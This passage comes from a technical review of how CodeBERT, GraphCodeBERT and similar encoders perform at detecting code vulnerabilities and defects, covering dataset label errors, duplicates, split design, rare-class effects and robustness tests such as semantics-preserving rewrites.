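| SUBINC: number of non-decreasing subarrays | 6,484 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 76.0% |
| SUMTRIAN: largest path sum in a triangle of numbers | 21,187 | 43.1% | 64.9% | 69.0% |

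The "symbol counts" classifier receives only the number of times each symbol appears in a program's syntax tree, not the order of the symbols. It still beats the constant answer by 17 to 22 points. These crude features are useful because every program in the set attempts the same task. In SUBINC, for example, a program that checks every subarray with nested loops is likely to run out of time on a long array, so a classifier can learn to associate nested loops with timeouts. In a problem with short arrays, the same loops would finish in time and the association would be wrong.

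Thousands of judged attempts can also partly replace the missing problem statement, because they show what accepted solutions to each problem look like. An encoder trained on all the problems together would first have to identify which problem a program attempts, but this is easy, as CodeBERT identified with 98.2% accuracy which of 104 problems a C program solved in the 2023 study.

The 33,822 programs in the recent studies probably come from the same four problems, but they are not a simple subset of the original data. Phan and colleagues list 47,064 submissions in five classes, only three of which have at least 3,703 submissions, the size of the smallest class in the newer version. Someone may have merged the two smallest original classes, which total 3,889 submissions. Phan and colleagues call one of these two classes "syntax error", but the name is doubtful because they also say they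 removed programs that would not compile. The newer split also looks random, because its test set is 20% of the data to the nearest program, and a split by problem would be unlikely to come out so exactly.

If this is right, the model is 85% accurate at predicting the verdict on a new attempt at a problem after training on thousands of other attempts at the same problem. The score is weak evidence of how the model would do on a fifth problem.

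### LineVul's scores on Big-Vul

The highest well-known score for CodeBERT in vulnerability detection comes from *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022), a fine-tuned version that also points to suspicious lines. It was trained and tested on Big-Vul, a set of 188,636 C and C++ functions from 348 GitHub projects. Just under 6% of the functions are labeled vulnerable. Trained on 80% of the data and tested on 10%, LineVul reached a precision of 97%, a recall of 86% and an F1 of 0.91. The best earlier system in the comparison, a graph network called IVDetect, had an F1 of 0.35.

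These figures mean that LineVul found roughly 940 of the 1,090 vulnerable functions in Big-Vul's test set of 18,864 functions and raised about 30 false alarms, wrongly flagging about 0.2% of the clean functions. On Devign, CodeBERT found 600 of 1,255 vulnerable functions and raised 363 false alarms, wrongly flagging 25% of the clean functions (see the table of counts in the first section). Both experiments fine-tuned CodeBERT for the same task on mostly the same programming language, so the difference must come largely from the data.

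Fu and Tantithamthavorn also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered:

| Tokeniser | Starting weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of words | CodeBERT's | 0.91 |
| Pieces of words | Random | 0.80 |
| Whole words | CodeBERT's | 0.42 |
| Whole words | Random | 0.39 |

A network with no pre-training on code reached 0.80, so most of the score does not depend on what CodeBERT learned in pre-training. Splitting words into pieces made a far larger difference than pre-training did. Fu and Tantithamthavorn suggest that splitting helps the model represent rare names, such as `unPremulSkImageToPremul`. That may be true, but rare names could also help the model recognise a project or a near-copy of a training function and guess the label without using the flaw itself. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

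LineVul ranks the lines of a flagged function by adding up the attention scores of each line's tokens over all twelve layers. At least one vulnerable line was among the top ten in 65% of the vulnerable functions that it correctly flagged, compared with 15% for the static analyser Cppcheck. However, about 17% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions have fewer than ten lines, so any complete ranking would succeed on those.

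### Defect prediction on changed functions and commits

Tests on project histories give much less consistent results. In *Pre-trained Model-based Software Defect Prediction for Edge-cloud Systems*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected merged pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers accepted) from four projects in Go, a language included in CodeBERT's pre-training. They chose pull requests whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "bug". For each function that a pull request changed, they labelled the old version "defective" and the new version "clean". The model received each version's code and the pull request's message.

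The study split each project's data at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and also tested the trained models on the other projects. The scores below are AUCs, where AUC is the chance that the model gives a random defective function a higher defect score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test project | CodeBERT, trained on the same project | CodeBERT, trained on another | GraphCodeBERT, trained on the same project | GraphCodeBERT, trained on another |
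|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeX | 0.764 | 0.510–0.548 | 0.676 | 0.483–0.526 |
| KubeEdge | 0.502 | 0.494–0.514 | 0.841 | 0.455–0.516 |
| OpenShift installer | 0.923 | 0.507–0.537 | 0.909 | 0.488–0.494 |
| Traefik | 0.513 | 0.506–0.520 | 0.545 | 0.491–0.510 |

Within a project, the scores range from chance level to excellent. Across projects, they are all close to chance, even for the OpenShift model that scored above 0.9 on its own project. Some of these failures are hard to see from F1 alone. CodeBERT's F1 on KubeEdge was 0.667, but the dataset was built so that half of the functions are defective, and labeling every function defective gives the same score.

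Kwon and colleagues attribute the poor results on Traefik to a lack of data. Traefik has the fewest changed functions, 3,600, but EdgeX did clearly better with only 3,828. Another possible cause is the number of functions changed per pull request, which averages 8.6 for Traefik, 12.3 for EdgeX, 18.1 for KubeEdge and 57.7 for OpenShift. GraphCodeBERT's scores rise in the same order. A pull request that changes 58 functions often makes much the same edit in many of them. A random split puts some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can learn what the old and new versions look like without learning what makes code defective. However, the total number of functions rises in the same order as the scores, and four projects are too few to decide between the two explanations.

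*CCT5* (2023) reports results for CodeBERT on 27,319 whole commits from 21 Java projects, 8.5% of which introduced a defect. CodeBERT was trained and validated on 80% of each project's commits and tested on the other 20%. It had an AUC of 0.856 but an F1 of only 0.375, compared with about 0.16 for calling every commit defective. The F1 can be low despite the high AUC because there are over ten times as many clean commits as defective ones. A model can therefore rank most defective commits above most clean ones and still produce many false alarms. A team could use such a model to decide which commits to review first, but could not rely on any single warning.

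### What a random split can and cannot show

A random split draws the training and test sets from the same pool of examples. If the pool contains no duplicates, a model cannot score well by memorising individual examples, and its test accuracy is a sound estimate of its accuracy on new examples from that pool. A random split is also a fair way to compare two models. CodeBERT's 63% on Devign is therefore good evidence that the model has learned something that separates the two labels in QEMU and FFmpeg.

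The estimate no longer holds when the proportions of the classes change. Almost half of Devign's functions are vulnerable, far more than in ordinary code. Zhou and colleagues retested their graph network on samples in which only 10% of functions were vulnerable, and its F1 fell from 73% to 41% on QEMU and from 74% to 35% on FFmpeg. The counts for CodeBERT lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose that it still finds 47.8% of vulnerable functions and still flags 24.6% of clean ones. If 10% of functions are vulnerable, its precision is

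0.1 × 0.478 / (0.1 × 0.478 + 0.9 × 0.246) ≈ 0.18

so about four in five warnings would be false, compared with fewer than two in five on the Devign test set.

A random split also puts code from every large project in both the training and test sets. Kwon and colleagues' results show how much this can matter, and *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models* (2022) found that neural code models in general performed significantly worse on unfamiliar projects, even when the possible labels stayed the same. One reason it gives is that developers on different projects follow different naming conventions. A model can use a project's typical names as clues to the label, which raises its score on a random split because the same names appear in the test set.

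A random split also lets the model train on functions written after those in the test set, whereas in practice a team has to train on past code and apply the model to future code. Fu and Tantithamthavorn state that they did not test LineVul chronologically. Zhou and colleagues tested their graph network on 112 vulnerable functions from 40 recently published vulnerabilities and report an accuracy of 74%. But that test contained no clean functions, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

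## Re-tests with cleaner labels, later code and new projects

The encoders score much lower on stricter tests. In one study, CodeBERT's F1 was 0.63 on Big-Vul but 0.21 on PrimeVul, a newer dataset with more accurate labels. On unfamiliar projects, CodeBERT has sometimes done no better than guessing.

A model's score can fall on a re-test for three main reasons. The new labels may be more accurate, so the model no longer gains by reproducing old labelling mistakes. Vulnerable functions may be rarer, which lowers precision even if the model behaves exactly as before. The code may also differ from the training code in ways the model can't handle. Only this third reason is a failure on unfamiliar code. Most published comparisons change several of these factors at once, so separating their effects takes some arithmetic.

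The problem predates the use of these encoders. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) found that the F1 of earlier detectors fell by an average of about 73% on real-world code, and by about 54% even after retraining on such code.

### Wrong labels in the older datasets

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked samples of 50 functions labelled "vulnerable". Three people examined each function, its fix and the public records of the flaw, then decided by majority vote. For Big-Vul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, the team reused figures from the earlier *DiverseVul* study. Risse and colleagues ran a similar check on 100 functions per dataset, which took two security researchers more than 150 hours.

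| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Ding and colleagues | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Risse and colleagues | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47% | 0.6% |
| Big-Vul | 25% | 39% | 12.7% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | – | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | – | 0% |

The two results for Devign differ by more than chance would easily explain, so the teams probably applied different standards. Ding and colleagues, for example, did not count a function as vulnerable if the flaw spanned several functions. Both teams still found that most "vulnerable" labels in Devign and Big-Vul are wrong.

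Risse and colleagues traced 27 of the 50 wrong labels in Devign to commits that the dataset's creators had mistaken for vulnerability fixes. In Big-Vul and DiverseVul, the most common cause was that a function had been changed to accommodate a fix elsewhere. For example, a fix had added a parameter to one function, so its callers had to change too. Other wrong labels came from unrelated edits, such as new comments.

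Label errors also limit a good detector's score. If every "clean" label in Devign's test set is right but only 24% of the 1,255 "vulnerable" labels are, a perfect detector would flag 301 functions and match 1,778 of the 2,732 labels, an accuracy of 65%. If 47% of the "vulnerable" labels are right, its accuracy would be 76%. CodeBERT's 63% is close to the lower figure, but it flags 963 functions, so it can't be anywhere near perfect. Under the 24% estimate, accuracy on Devign barely separates a perfect detector from a model that has learned which functions tend to change in security-related commits. Correcting the labels would raise the perfect detector's score and probably lower the other model's.

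### Copies, and training on the future

Memorising training functions could inflate a model's scores on Big-Vul and CVEfixes, but it could hardly do so on Devign, where only 0.6% of the vulnerable test functions have an exact copy in the training set.

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, counted duplicates in seven datasets, treating each entry as a pair of versions from before and after a fix. In CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs were repeats. Big-Vul includes functions that the fix did not change, which probably explains why the two versions were identical in 94% of its pairs. The 10,632 pairs that remained are close to its total of 10,900 vulnerable functions. The datasets also overlap. About 70% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also appear in DiverseVul, so PrimeVul is not an independent test for a model trained on DiverseVul.

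Random splits also let a model train on code written after the code it is tested on, which Ding and colleagues call time travel. The training set can contain the fixed version of a function whose older, vulnerable version is in the test set. In one case, a single QEMU commit fixed the same flaw in the same way in several functions, and the random split spread them across the training, validation and test sets.

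### How Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul

PrimeVul combines security-related commits from Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. Ding and colleagues left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. To find copies, they stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from every function and compared hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. They kept one copy of each function and discarded any function in which a commit had changed only the formatting.

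A function counts as vulnerable if it satisfies either of two rules:

- **PrimeVul-OneFunc:** it is the only function that a security-related commit changed.
- **PrimeVul-NVDCheck:** the flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, names the function. It is also enough if the description names the file and the commit changed no other function there.

In hand-checked samples, 86% of the labels from the OneFunc rule and 92% of those from NVDCheck were correct. PrimeVul labels the fixed versions, and the unchanged functions in the same commits, as clean. It contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 clean functions from 755 projects, so about 3% are vulnerable. A flaw whose fix touches several functions often satisfies neither rule, so PrimeVul probably overrepresents flaws with small, local fixes.

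Ding and colleagues sorted the commits by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. They kept all functions from a commit in the same set. The test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 clean functions.

The PrimeVul paper also introduced the vulnerability detection score, which is the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when its threshold is set so that at most 0.5% of clean functions trigger a false alarm. A lower score is better. On PrimeVul's test set, this limit allows 126 false alarms.

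Finally, the test set includes 564 pairs of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, which share at least 80% of their text. The earlier `read_sample` function with and without its bounds check differs in a similar way. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and does not flag the fixed one.

### CodeBERT's results on PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues tested CodeBERT but not RoBERTa or GraphCodeBERT. The missed share in this table is the vulnerability detection score.

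| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Missed at 0.5% false alarms | Pairs right | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 95.6% | 0.629 | 81.8% | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 0.045 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 96.9% | 0.209 | 88.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

UniXcoder, the similar encoder mentioned earlier, followed the same pattern, with F1 scores of 0.65, 0.02 and 0.21.

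Accuracy is not a useful measure on PrimeVul, because labelling every function "clean" would be 97.3% accurate. CodeBERT's accuracy and F1 after training on PrimeVul imply that it found about 107 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raised about 223 false alarms. Roughly a third of its warnings were right, compared with 2.7% for functions picked at random, so it had learned something useful, but it missed about 85% of the vulnerable functions.

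It did much worse on the pairs. It cleared both versions in 486 pairs, flagged both in 64, got 10 right and reversed 4. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, provide a baseline for reading such counts. A model that flags every function with the same probability p, whatever the code, gets a share p(1 − p) of pairs right and reverses an equal share. What matters is therefore how far the right pairs outnumber the reversed ones. Ten against four is weak evidence, since 14 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. (GPT-4 also failed on most pairs, as the section on larger models explains.)

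CodeBERT's F1 of 0.63 on Big-Vul is far below the 0.91 that Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported for LineVul, which is also a fine-tuned CodeBERT. The reason is unclear, but differences in data preparation may contribute. The 0.63 is the fair comparison for CodeBERT's 0.21 on PrimeVul because both scores come from the same study.

### What rarer vulnerabilities do to precision

On Devign's test set, CodeBERT has a recall of 47.8%, a false-positive rate (the share of clean functions it flags) of 24.6% and a precision of 62%. At the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be about 18% if 10% of functions were vulnerable.

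If 3% of functions were vulnerable, as in PrimeVul, CodeBERT would flag 14 of the 30 vulnerable functions in every 1,000 and 239 of the 970 clean ones. Only 14 of its 253 warnings would be right, a precision of about 6%. Its F1 would fall from 0.54 to 0.10, although the model would be no worse at telling vulnerable functions from clean ones.

CodeBERT's F1 of 0.21 on PrimeVul is therefore not necessarily worse than its 0.54 on Devign. The comparison is rough, partly because a model trained on data where vulnerabilities are rare learns to flag fewer functions.

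The same method shows how much of the drop from Big-Vul to PrimeVul comes from rarity. If 5.8% of Big-Vul's test functions are vulnerable, CodeBERT's accuracy and F1 imply a recall of 65% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%. With those rates and PrimeVul's proportion of vulnerable functions, F1 would be about 0.50. Rarity therefore accounts for roughly a third of the fall from 0.63 to 0.21. The rest combines better labels, the removal of copies and the use of later code, and the study doesn't separate them. (The later section on detectors that compare new code with past code covers the Prom study, which also found a drop over time.)

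The rarity of vulnerable functions might also make training harder, because the model has few examples to learn from. Ding and colleagues tested this by giving errors on vulnerable functions up to 40 times the normal weight when they trained UniXcoder. F1 rose by a few hundredths at best, and the model still missed around 90% of vulnerable functions at the 0.5% threshold.

Known vulnerabilities are much rarer in a whole codebase than in PrimeVul. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) tested LineVul on every function in ten large projects. Only 1,110 of the 914,359 test functions were known to be vulnerable. LineVul raised 114,629 false alarms, and its precision fell to 1%, from 96% on Big-Vul.

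The rarity of vulnerable functions alone would have lowered the precision to about a third, given LineVul's original false-positive rate of about 0.2%. The rest of the fall came from a rise in that rate to 12.6%, so LineVul behaved differently on the new code. Some of the false alarms, though probably not most, may be undiscovered flaws, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues call the remaining functions "uncertain" instead of clean.

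LineVul's recall of 90% in this test is probably too high, because the vulnerable functions came from Big-Vul, the dataset LineVul was trained on. The reported AUC of 0.58 must be wrong, because a model with that recall and false-positive rate has an AUC of at least 0.79.

### When the function alone does not settle the label

Better labels cannot help if the classifier's input lacks the information needed to choose the correct label. Ding and colleagues raise this possibility, and Risse and colleagues set out to measure it.

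They found that the flaw could not be identified from the function alone in any of the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable. Depending on the dataset, 43–52% of the functions required knowing how another function behaves, and 40–47% required knowing what values the callers pass in, as with the `strcpy` function in the first section. The rest depended on global variables, macros, type definitions or the system running the program.

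Risse and colleagues then took 90 functions labeled "clean" and tried to invent reasonable surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

If the function rarely determines the label, something else must explain the high scores. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier based on decision trees, using only the number of times each word appears in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 on Big-Vul and an accuracy of 63.2% on Devign, within CodeBERT's published range of 62.1–63.8%. CodeBERT may use more than word counts, but its Devign score is not evidence that it does. Word counts worked much less well on DiverseVul, where the classifier's F1 was only 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best published model.

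None of the 151 functions had a self-contained flaw, so the true share of such flaws in these datasets is probably below about 2%. This is strong evidence that a function's code alone is rarely enough to judge with certainty whether it is vulnerable, but weaker evidence against using the code to estimate risk. A function that copies data without checking its length may be more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks, even if neither can be judged for certain. The 82 invented contexts show that clean functions could be dangerous, but not that they are as likely to be dangerous as the vulnerable ones.

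Li, Bui and colleagues built a test set, BenchVul, from flaws that are visible within one function. It has 50 vulnerable functions and their fixes for each of 25 especially dangerous types of weakness. Seven researchers reviewed 275 of the pairs and accepted 92% as real, self-contained and correctly labelled. A language model wrote some of the examples because real ones were too scarce, which fits the finding that flaws visible within one function are rare in the older datasets.

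Cichoń and Dmitruk offer a partial counterargument. They trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of language models, using pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions of similar length. It ranked the vulnerable version higher in 78% of pairs, compared with 64% for a method based on word statistics, so the text of a function does contain some usable information. But this signal correlates with code that patches add, so the classifier may recognise what a typical fix looks like without detecting the flaw.

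Other studies have changed the model's input or the question it is asked. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested 13 large language models and concluded that tests without context had underestimated them. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) agrees that a single function is often not enough, but found that simply adding surrounding code does not solve the problem. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with explained reports of potential flaws, since whether each flaw is real depends on the surrounding code. Instead of accuracy, it measures the share of known vulnerabilities found and the number of reports a person must read to confirm one vulnerability.

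### New data with the same class balance

BenchVul also makes it possible to rule out the rarity of vulnerable functions as an explanation. Li, Bui and colleagues trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on eight datasets, then tested each model on held-out functions from its own dataset and on BenchVul. Half of the functions in every test were vulnerable, so guessing would score 50%. TitanVul is a training set the team compiled from seven older ones.

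| Training dataset | CodeBERT, own dataset | CodeBERT, BenchVul | GraphCodeBERT, own dataset | GraphCodeBERT, BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 69.1% | 53.0% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| CVEfixes | 61.6% | 55.2% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| SafeCoder | 63.7% | 60.4% | 66.6% | 64.8% |
| CleanVul | 56.1% | 56.6% | 61.5% | 66.4% |
| DiverseVul | 50.5% | 59.3% | 55.4% | 60.4% |
| PrimeVul | 52.6% | 58.3% | 53.7% | 66.9% |
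| VulnPatchPairs | 50.3% | 50.7% | 54.6% | 58.5% |
| TitanVul | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.5% | 56.0% |

The models trained on Big-Vul lost the most, 16 points for CodeBERT and 12 for GraphCodeBERT. Much of what they had learned was specific to Big-Vul. A difference in programming languages does not seem to be the main reason for the drop, because UniXcoder still fell from 77.6% to 55.2% on BenchVul's C and C++ functions alone.

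However, with four of the training sets, both models did better on BenchVul than on their own dataset. Unfamiliar code is not always harder, and flaws visible within one function may be easier to learn. The language model that wrote some of the fixes also added comments explaining them, which could have revealed the correct label if the comments stayed in the test.

Label quality may matter for training too. GraphCodeBERT got its best result on BenchVul after training on PrimeVul, and one of its worst after training on Big-Vul. It also beat CodeBERT with all eight training sets, by five points on average, although the two are about level on Devign. This is the best evidence so far that GraphCodeBERT performs better on new code, but the eight comparisons are not independent because they all use the same test functions.

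### New languages and fields

Viet, Kim and Quang (2026), in *Evaluating the Out-of-Domain Generalization in Source Code Vulnerability Detection*, also found that GraphCodeBERT did better than CodeBERT. They trained both models on Devign and tested them on Juliet, a collection of artificial C and C++ examples. CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.65 and GraphCodeBERT's from 0.81 to 0.71. When they trained on Juliet and tested on Devign, CodeBERT scored 0.61 and GraphCodeBERT 0.63.

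The direction of these results is plausible, but the numbers are doubtful. After training only on Juliet's artificial code, CodeBERT had 63% precision and 59% recall on Devign, better than the 62% and 48% of the CodeBERT model that Rathnasuriya and colleagues trained on Devign itself. The published size of each drop is also unreliable, because Viet and colleagues seem to compare every result with the Devign score, even for models trained on other datasets.

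Le and colleagues trained a separate CodeBERT model for each of Kotlin, Swift and Rust, so their study does not test transfer between languages. The F1 scores were 0.25 on Kotlin, 0.37 on Swift and 0.43 on Rust. Flagging every function as vulnerable would score about 0.29 on Kotlin, which is better than CodeBERT, but only 0.14 on Rust. Each Kotlin test set had just four vulnerable functions, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by 25 percentage points. Averaging over ten random splits only partly reduces this noise. *Early Comparative Evaluation of Transformer Models for Multilingual Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found large differences between languages for RoBERTa and CodeBERT, with better results on HTML than on Python, JavaScript or PHP.

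The clearest failure on unfamiliar code is in *BioDefect*, where Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBERT on Devign and tested it on three programs for analysing biological data. The table includes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely predictions follow the labels. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| Test code | Share defective | Precision | Recall | MCC |
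|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 46% | 61.0% | 52.7% | 0.24 |
| Scanpy (Python) | 6.7% | 5.4% | 42.3% | −0.04 |
| BWA (C/C++) | 3.5% | 3.0% | 56.7% | −0.04 |
| Bowtie2 (C/C++) | 2.2% | 2.0% | 54.8% | −0.01 |

On all three programs, precision was slightly below the share of defective functions, so picking functions at random would have worked as well. The rarity of defects cannot explain this, because if CodeBERT had had the same recall and false-positive rate on Scanpy as on Devign, its precision would have been about 12% and its MCC about 0.13.

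However, the task changed along with the code. Devign's labels mark security flaws, whereas Xu and colleagues count any fault the developers later fixed, which can include scientific errors. BWA and Bowtie2 have only 10 and 14 defective functions, so their results are imprecise.

Training on earlier versions of Scanpy raised CodeBERT's F1 on a later version from 0.10 to 0.45, but the same model found no defects in Bowtie2 and almost none in BWA. Even the Scanpy result may be too high. The clean training examples are 941 functions from version 1.9.0, and the test set is the 941 functions of version 1.9.1. Xu and colleagues state that the two sets do not overlap, but few functions are likely to have changed between such close versions, so CodeBERT may have been trained on many of the clean test functions.

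## Tests that rewrite code without changing what it does

Rewriting tests are more controlled than re-tests on new datasets because they change only how the code is written. Researchers rename a function's variables or restructure its statements without changing what it does, then compare the model's labels for the two versions. Whether the function is vulnerable depends on what it does, so the correct label stays the same. If the model's label changes, one of the two labels must be wrong, even if the correct one is unknown.

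Here is a harmless rewrite of an invented function that adds up an array:

```c
int sum(int *a, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        total += a[i];
    }
    return total;
}
```

```c
int sum(int *values, int count) {
    int result = 0;
    int k = 0;
    while (k < count) {
        result = result + values[k];
        k += 1;
    }
    return result;
}
```

Both versions add the same numbers in the same order, and both read past the end of the array if the caller passes too large a length.

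Such rewrites are safe only under certain conditions, which *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out. For example, a `for` loop can be turned into a `while` loop by moving the increment to the end of the body only if the body has no `continue` statement, which would skip the increment. Researchers who ignore these conditions may add a real bug and then count the model's response to it as a mistake.

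### Renaming variables

In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on Devign. For each test function that a model labelled correctly, a program searched for new variable names that would change the label. It considered only names that suited the surrounding code, and four experienced programmers rated the naturalness of the results at about 4 out of 5 on average. Renaming `buffer` to `queue`, for example, changed the label of a one-line function that checks whether a buffer is empty.

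The search found variable names that flipped 53.6% of CodeBERT's correct predictions and 77.0% of GraphCodeBERT's. Both models were about 64% accurate on the original functions, so their accuracy with these names would be roughly 30% and 15%, respectively. GraphCodeBERT's worse result is surprising because renaming a variable doesn't change any edges in the data-flow graph the model uses.

These are worst-case figures. Renaming lowers accuracy much less when nobody searches for names that mislead the model. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, renamed functions and their parameters without such a search, and the accuracy of six models fell by about one percentage point or less. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* replaced variable names and strings with placeholders such as `VAR0`. Balanced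 accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean functions labelled clean, fell by 1% on average. The models missed more vulnerable functions but raised fewer false alarms, so they had probably been treating some names as signs of a vulnerability.

A small change in accuracy can hide a larger number of changed labels. If renaming makes 10% of a model's answers wrong and corrects another 9%, accuracy falls by one point although 19% of the labels have changed. (A later section describes a system that exploits this by rewriting code to correct wrong predictions.)

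Yang and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust by adding renamed functions to the training set and fine-tuning both models again. The new versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT correctly labelled 88.1% and 89.0% of the renamed test functions that had misled the originals. However, the search had chosen those names to mislead the original models, so these results do not show how many other names would mislead the retrained ones.

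### Training on rewritten code

Risse and Böhme tested whether training on one kind of rewrite helps with others. They used ten kinds, including renaming, reordering, and adding comments or code that never runs. An eleventh picked one of the ten at random for each function. (One of the ten, changing the order of a function's parameters, preserves the program's behaviour only if every call changes to match.)

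They fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and four other models on Devign. The accuracies on rewritten code in this table are averages over the different rewrites:

| Training functions | Test functions | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.1% | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| Original | Rewritten | 61.7% | 64.0% | 63.2% |
| Rewritten | Rewritten in the same way | 65.1% | 64.9% | 65.0% |
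| Rewritten | Rewritten in a different way | 61.1% | 63.4% | 62.5% |

Training on the same rewrite used in testing restored an average of 69% of the lost accuracy, while training on a different one made the loss 30% larger on average. All six models followed this pattern. On a second dataset, VulDeePecker, training on matching rewrites restored 66% of the lost F1, while training on different ones made the loss 78% larger. The models had learned to ignore the rewrite they were trained on but were still sensitive to others.

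Part of the additional loss may come from how Risse and Böhme prepared the training data. By their description, they rewrote every training function instead of adding rewritten copies to the originals, so the models were never fine-tuned on unmodified code.

Training on a mixture of rewrites worked better. When each training function received a random rewrite from a set that excluded the one used in the test, the models regained part of the lost accuracy. But some of the rewrites are similar, since several add comments, so the models may have benefited from training on a rewrite much like the one in the test.

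Further pre-training has also had limited success. He and colleagues continued pre-training CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on rewritten Java and Python functions, training the models to produce similar vectors for different versions of the same function. They then fine-tuned the models to identify which of 104 contest problems a C or C++ program solves, and applied six kinds of rewrite at once to the test programs.

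| Model | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Rewritten programs, after extra pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 98.5% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 98.7% | 52.0% | 52.7% |

Across four models and four datasets, the extra pre-training recovered a median of 8.7% of the lost accuracy on this task. The losses are much larger than in Risse and Böhme's experiment, but the tests are not directly comparable because He et al. combined several rewrites, replaced every variable name with a random string, and had the models choose among many more labels.

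### Functions before and after a fix

A good detector should ignore harmless edits but change its label when an edit removes a flaw. To test this, Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, which contains about 13,100 functions labelled "vulnerable" in Devign, each paired with its fixed version. A model that always gives both versions the same label scores exactly 50%.

| Model | Trained on Devign, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on Devign |
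|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 29.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 34.2% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Average of six models | 43.4% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

After training on Devign, even the best of the six models scored only 52.7% on the pairs. CodeBERT's score is far below 50%, which means that it often flagged the fixed version and cleared the vulnerable one. Accuracy on pairs is

1/2 + (share of pairs right − share of pairs reversed) / 2

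so a score of 29.4% requires CodeBERT to reverse at least 41% of the pairs.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Reversing each of CodeBERT's answers would give 70.6% accuracy, yet the best model trained on the pairs themselves reached only 61.6%. The exact size of CodeBERT's failure is therefore doubtful. It is safer to conclude only that none of the six models learned from Devign to tell vulnerable functions from their fixes.

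Devign's label errors also limit the possible score on the pairs. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of its "vulnerable" functions and found a flaw in 68, no flaw in 23, and could not decide on the other 9. A later check by Risse and colleagues put the share with a flaw at 47%. If that figure is right and both versions are clean in the remaining pairs, a perfect detector would match only one of the two labels in each of those pairs and score 0.47 + 0.53 / 2, or 73.5%. Missing context would make even that score hard to reach.

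The reversals may occur partly because the models are more likely to label longer functions vulnerable. In PrimeVul, longer functions are more often vulnerable, and Bian and colleagues found that 81% of fixes make a function longer. When they lengthened vulnerable functions with wordless comments, which don't change what the code does, CodeBERT's probability of "vulnerable" tended to rise. For the SerenityOS function described earlier, the comments alone were enough to change the prediction to "vulnerable".

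When a fix made a function more than 15% longer, CodeBERT rated the vulnerable version as more likely to be vulnerable in only 25.8% of pairs. Bian and colleagues then built a detector that reduces the influence of length, partly by averaging its predictions over several fixed lengths. It ranked 48.4% of these pairs correctly, which is much better than CodeBERT but still no better than guessing. It ranked 59.4% of all pairs correctly.

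### Classifiers that only count features of the code

If a model relies heavily on features such as length, a much simpler classifier given only those features should do about as well. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) tested this on PrimeVul in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*. They calculated 23 measures for each function, such as the number of local variables, the number of pointer operations and how deeply its loops are nested. They then trained an ensemble of standard classifiers on these measures, with a ten-minute limit.

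| Classifier | Parameters | F1 on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 0.207 |
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 0.203 |
| PDBERT, an encoder pre-trained on program dependencies | 125 million | 0.195 |
| LineVul, based on CodeBERT | 125 million | 0.185 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.044 |

The difference between UniXcoder and the 23 metrics is well within the margin of error. Using only the number of local variables gave over 90% of the F1 from all 23 metrics combined. The comparison did not include GraphCodeBERT.

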